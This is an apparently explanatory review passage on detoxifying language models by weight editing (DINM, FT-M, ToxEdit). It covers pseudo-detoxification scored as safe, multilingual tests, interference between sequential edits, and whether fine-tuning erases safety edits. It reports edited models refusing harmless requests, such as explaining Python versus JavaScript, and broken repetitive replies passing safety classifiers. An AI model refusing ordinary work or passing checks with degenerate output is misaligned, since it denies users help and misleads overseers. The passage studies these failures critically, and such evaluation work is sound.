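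Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM works because it partly erases toxicity from the weights, whereas DPO and supervised fine-tuning only bypass it. Using a probe like Lee and colleagues', they found that DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited weights in Mistral by 2.72% and didn't change the activations entering them. The unchanged activations are no evidence for this explanation, because DINM alters only one matrix and so can't affect anything computed before it for the same text. A reduction of 2.72% also seems small for such a large change in behaviour. Wang and colleagues call their account hypothetical, and say that DINM reduces the toxicity of these weights only to a certain extent.

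## Does detoxification by editing hold for new prompts, several harms at once and other languages?

Detoxification by editing holds up in only a few of the models tested, and some of its best scores come from models that no longer write proper replies. In a February 2026 robustness study, researchers applied two methods to six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Ministral-8B, Qwen2-7B and Qwen3-8B). The methods were DINM, which tunes one feed-forward matrix towards a safe reply, and FT-M, a fine-tuning method. Of the twelve combinations of method and model, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently across all nine languages tested.

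### Replies that count as safe because they are broken

SafeEdit's classifier checks whether a reply is harmful but not whether it makes sense, so a model that answers every request by repeating one word gets a perfect score. The researchers call this pseudo-detoxification.

Suppose an edited model receives 50 harmful requests. It gives 2 harmful replies, 30 that repeat one word endlessly and 18 proper refusals. The usual score counts every reply that isn't harmful as a success, so the model scores 96%, although it properly refused only 36% of the requests.

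To find such cases, the researchers wrote a program that flags a reply if one token makes up most of it, repeated phrases cover most of it, or its end runs in a loop. They designed it to catch only extreme repetition. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge safety because SafeEdit's own classifier was trained only on English text.

They first ran DINM for 10 steps with a learning rate (step size) of 0.0005, and tested each edited model on 50 SafeEdit items. Unsafe replies almost disappeared, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetitions. Only Qwen2-7B gave harmless replies without noticeable repetition.

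This casts doubt on the high scores that Wang and colleagues reported for DINM, since they used a kind of classifier that can label broken text as safe. They had noticed that DINM made replies repetitive but still counted those replies as safe. It is unclear how many of the replies they counted as safe were broken, because the damage depends heavily on the settings.

### Stronger edits remove more harm but cause more repetition

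The researchers varied the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 and the number of steps from 1 to 15. In Mistral-7B, large learning rates removed nearly all unsafe replies but left the model repeating itself. With small learning rates, unsafe replies declined gradually as the steps increased, but repetition also rose, and the improvement levelled off while many replies were still unsafe. The other models behaved similarly, except that Qwen2-7B didn't noticeably degenerate under DINM, though it did under FT-M.

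The trade-off also occurs with other methods. In a 2025 experiment on GPT-2 XL, editing random layers reduced toxicity the most, from 62.86% to 28.61%, but it also raised perplexity and made the text less coherent.

For their remaining tests, the researchers counted both unsafe and repetitive replies as failures, and picked the settings with the fewest failures for each model.

| Model | DINM: learning rate | DINM: steps | FT-M: learning rate | FT-M: steps |
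|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.0001 | 14 | 0.00005 | 5 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.00005 | 6 | 0.00005 | 6 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.00005 | 12 | 0.00001 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00005 | 2 | 0.00001 | 10 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0005 | 13 | 0.00005 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0005 | 13 | 0.00005 | 14 |

For DINM, the best learning rate was ten times as high for the Qwen models as for Mistral-7B, which also tolerated only two steps. Editing a new model would therefore require a new search for settings. Even then, the results may not carry over to new items, because the models' English results differed between the 50 tuning items and the 100 items of the main test.

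### Several harms in one model

A model in real use would need protection against many kinds of harmful request. The researchers used DINM to edit the same model on ten unsafe items from SafeEdit, one after another. After each edit they tested the model on all ten, so the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

- In Llama2-7B it did.
- In Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the accumulated edits caused severe repetition.
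- Ministral-8B kept writing normally, but later edits interfered with earlier ones and unsafe replies increased.
- Qwen2-7B improved at first, then got worse after more than eight edits.

Ten edits is very few compared with the thousands of facts that some factual editors can add. But each DINM edit takes several gradient steps on a whole matrix, and nothing in its loss protects the refusals installed earlier. The test is also small, using only one random order of ten items for each model. The researchers reply that a robust method shouldn't depend on the order. They didn't try editing all ten items in one batch, which might reduce the interference.

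### Other languages

The multilingual test has 100 items, drawn from SafeEdit and from LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark. Each item exists in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Hindi, Vietnamese, Thai, Malay and Bengali. In one experiment, the researchers edited and tested a model in the same language. In a second, they edited it in English and tested it in the other eight languages.

DINM worked well on Qwen2-7B in both experiments. On the other models, its effect was much weaker outside English, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral-8B less safe in some languages. English edits mostly failed to protect those models against translated attacks. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM and sometimes made models less safe.

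The researchers also had two native Chinese speakers read Qwen2-7B's replies in English and Chinese. The table shows how many of the 100 replies were unsafe.

| Method | Edited in | Tested in | Before editing, Gemini | After editing, Gemini | After editing, human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | English | English | 84 | 7 | 3 |
| DINM | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 3 |
| DINM | English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 2 |
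| FT-M | English | English | 84 | 31 | 29 |
| FT-M | Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 82 | 82 |
| FT-M | English | Chinese | 86 | 41 | 41 |

The DINM results are strong, and the human readers agreed with Gemini on at least 95% of replies. Oddly, editing with FT-M in English halved the number of unsafe replies in Chinese, while editing in Chinese did almost nothing. The researchers conclude that FT-M's effect hardly transfers between languages, but these counts are at least a partial exception. The counts leave out repetition, though, so some of the apparent transfer could be broken text.

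The study's measure also doesn't test whether a model refuses harmless requests. All the test requests are harmful, and only unsafe or repetitive replies count as failures. A model that politely refused everything would score perfectly, so DINM's success on Qwen2-7B could come partly from refusing too much.

### ToxEdit: editing only the path for harmful requests

In *Adaptive Detoxification*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop edited models from refusing harmless requests. They found that LLaMA2-7B-Chat, after editing with DINM, refused to explain the main differences between Python and JavaScript. Mistral-7B, also edited with DINM, repeated "AI developed AI" in a loop when asked to draw a house with text characters.

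Their method, ToxEdit, leaves the original matrix in place and edits a copy. A detector then decides which of the two the model uses:

1. For each layer, a linear classifier learns to separate harmful from harmless requests, using the hidden state at the last token. Its training set has 4,000 harmful requests, some with attack prompts and some without, and 2,000 harmless ones.
2. ToxEdit picks the layer where the classifier does best on validation data. In all three models tested, this was between layers 10 and 15, and the classifier was almost perfect there.
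3. It copies that layer's second feed-forward matrix, $W_{proj}$, and tunes the copy for 10 steps on one harmful request with a safe reply. The loss has no term to protect ordinary answers, because ordinary requests shouldn't reach the copy.
4. When a user sends a request, the layer computes its key $k$ as usual and returns

$$m = \begin{cases} W_{proj}\,k & \text{if the detector finds the request harmless,}\\ W^*_{proj}\,k & \text{if it finds the request harmful,}\end{cases}$$

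where $W^*_{proj}$ is the edited copy.

Like DINM, ToxEdit also uses a safety instruction in the prompt.

Lu and colleagues measured refusal of harmless requests with a program that scores how similar in meaning the edited model's replies are to the original model's. The score falls when the model refuses or writes nonsense. They also measured the variety of phrases in these replies as an entropy. A reply that alternates evenly between two phrases scores 1, and one with 256 different phrases scores 8.

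The first two results columns in the table show the percentage of safe replies on SafeEdit. "New request" means that both the harmful question and the attack prompt differ from those in the edit.

| Model and method | Edited request | New request | Similarity on harmless requests | Variety of phrases | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, no edit | 14.8% | 31.4% | – | 7.89 | 64.8% |
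| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 82.2% | 93.8% | 64.7 | 6.42 | 63.0% |
| DINM | 82.9% | 99.8% | 3.9 | 1.20 | 63.0% |
| ToxEdit | 97.8% | 98.7% | 95.4 | 8.07 | 62.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat, no edit | 44.4% | 21.2% | – | 7.66 | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 97.7% | 38.8% | 76.0 | 7.32 | 55.4% |
| DINM | 96.0% | 77.5% | 13.6 | 3.43 | 53.4% |
| ToxEdit | 99.6% | 99.7% | 98.0 | 7.56 | 53.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, no edit | 8.4% | 17.8% | – | 7.41 | 59.2% |
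| Fine-tuning (FT-L) | 81.6% | 10.5% | 95.4 | 7.52 | 59.6% |
| DINM | 81.3% | 81.9% | 66.2 | 6.69 | 59.6% |
| ToxEdit | 91.6% | 99.9% | 94.6 | 7.22 | 59.4% |

On these measures, ToxEdit is clearly the best method. It resists nearly all new attacks and hardly changes replies to ordinary requests. But it lowered LLaMA2's score for summarizing news articles from 22.3 to 19.4, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the model refused to summarize some of them.

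The DINM results also show that TriviaQA accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of damage. LLaMA3's accuracy fell by less than two points, but its replies to harmless requests lost almost all resemblance to the originals. The TriviaQA figures for Mistral may also be unreliable, because three differently edited models, including one edited with WISE, all scored exactly 59.57%.

### Does ToxEdit answer the 2026 criticism?

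ToxEdit addresses the complaint about harmless requests better than the one about broken text, because it measures phrase variety only in replies to harmless requests. The original matrix handles those requests, so the figures don't cover replies that pass through the edited copy.

The edited copy seems to write badly. Lu and colleagues trained it with a learning rate of 0.0005 and 10 steps, the same settings that made several models repeat themselves under DINM in the February 2026 study. When they removed the detector from LLaMA3, so that every request went through the edited copy, the variety score fell from 8.07 to 2.47 and similarity on harmless requests fell from 95.4 to 6.7, while the share of safe replies rose slightly. The detector therefore keeps ordinary requests away from the damaged copy but doesn't repair it. The refusals that Lu and colleagues print are coherent, but these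 are a few chosen examples, and they acknowledge that ToxEdit still sometimes repeats sentences.

Protection for harmless requests also depends on the detector's training data. Lu and colleagues retrained it on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests from other sources. LLaMA3 still resisted nearly all attacks, but its similarity score on harmless requests fell from 95 to about 65, the same as with plain fine-tuning. This suggests that the original score came largely from training on harmless requests like those in the test. When the training set contained no examples of attacks, safe replies to new requests fell from 98.7% to 74.4%.

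Lu and colleagues tested only in English and didn't test several edits in one model. Sending all harmful requests to one copy of the model might reduce the need for repeated edits, but the detector would still have to detect harm in languages it hadn't been trained on.

### Do such edits survive later fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune an edited model for a new task, and anybody who downloads its weights can do the same. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested how well factual edits survive this fine-tuning. They used AlphaEdit to make 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama2-7B, then fine-tuned the model on unrelated commonsense questions. Success on the edit prompts fell from 93.2% to 50.5% with LoRA and to 24.4% when they fine-tuned all the weights.

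How much fine-tuning weakens earlier edits varies a great deal. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered edit success from 99.1% to 84.5%, while full fine-tuning lowered it only to 98.7%. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that the damage depends on the editing method and the fine-tuning task.

Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning only the layers they hadn't edited removed more edits than fine-tuning every layer. So an edit can fail even if its own matrix stays the same, presumably because the keys reaching that matrix have changed. ToxEdit could be vulnerable too, since both its detector and its edited copy rely on hidden states from earlier layers.

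These experiments all concern facts. The nearest evidence on safety comes from *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (2025), which tested image generators. An edit to Stable Diffusion 1.4 meant to remove unsafe content raised the number of safe images from 28 to 36 and lowered the number of unsafe ones from 10 to 2. Fine-tuning with LoRA then partly reversed the improvement, and the same happened with FLUX, another image model. The samples are small, and image generators differ from language models in many ways. But the results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that a small weight change could restore toxic behaviour in GPT-2 after preference training. A detoxified language model may therefore not stay detoxified after fine-tuning, though this has not been tested directly.

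### What a sound test would need

A test of detoxification should check replies to harmful requests for broken text and count it as failure. The February 2026 study's repetition program is a good start, but it catches only extreme cases. For example, when asked what to feed a sick girlfriend, LLaMA3 edited with FT-L wrote several grammatical sentences about wanting to take care of her without naming a food.

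The test also needs harmless requests that look like harmful ones. Many of SafeEdit's ordinary requests, such as drafting an apology to a customer, are so far from any harm that even a crude detector should let them through. Questions about aiming a slingshot, an example from Lu and colleagues, or killing a frozen computer program are closer to the boundary. Harmless questions inside attack prompts would also be useful. ToxEdit's training set, as Lu and colleagues describe it, uses attack prompts only as examples of harm, so the detector may have learned to recognise the wording of an attack instead of the harm in the question.

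People should then read a sample of the replies from every model and language, including replies to the harmless requests. In the February 2026 study, the two readers checked replies only from Qwen2-7B, and only in English and Chinese. The researchers picked that model because it degenerated least. The readers agreed closely with Gemini, but this doesn't establish that Gemini judges the more damaged models correctly, or that it is reliable in Bengali and Hindi, where DINM did particularly badly.
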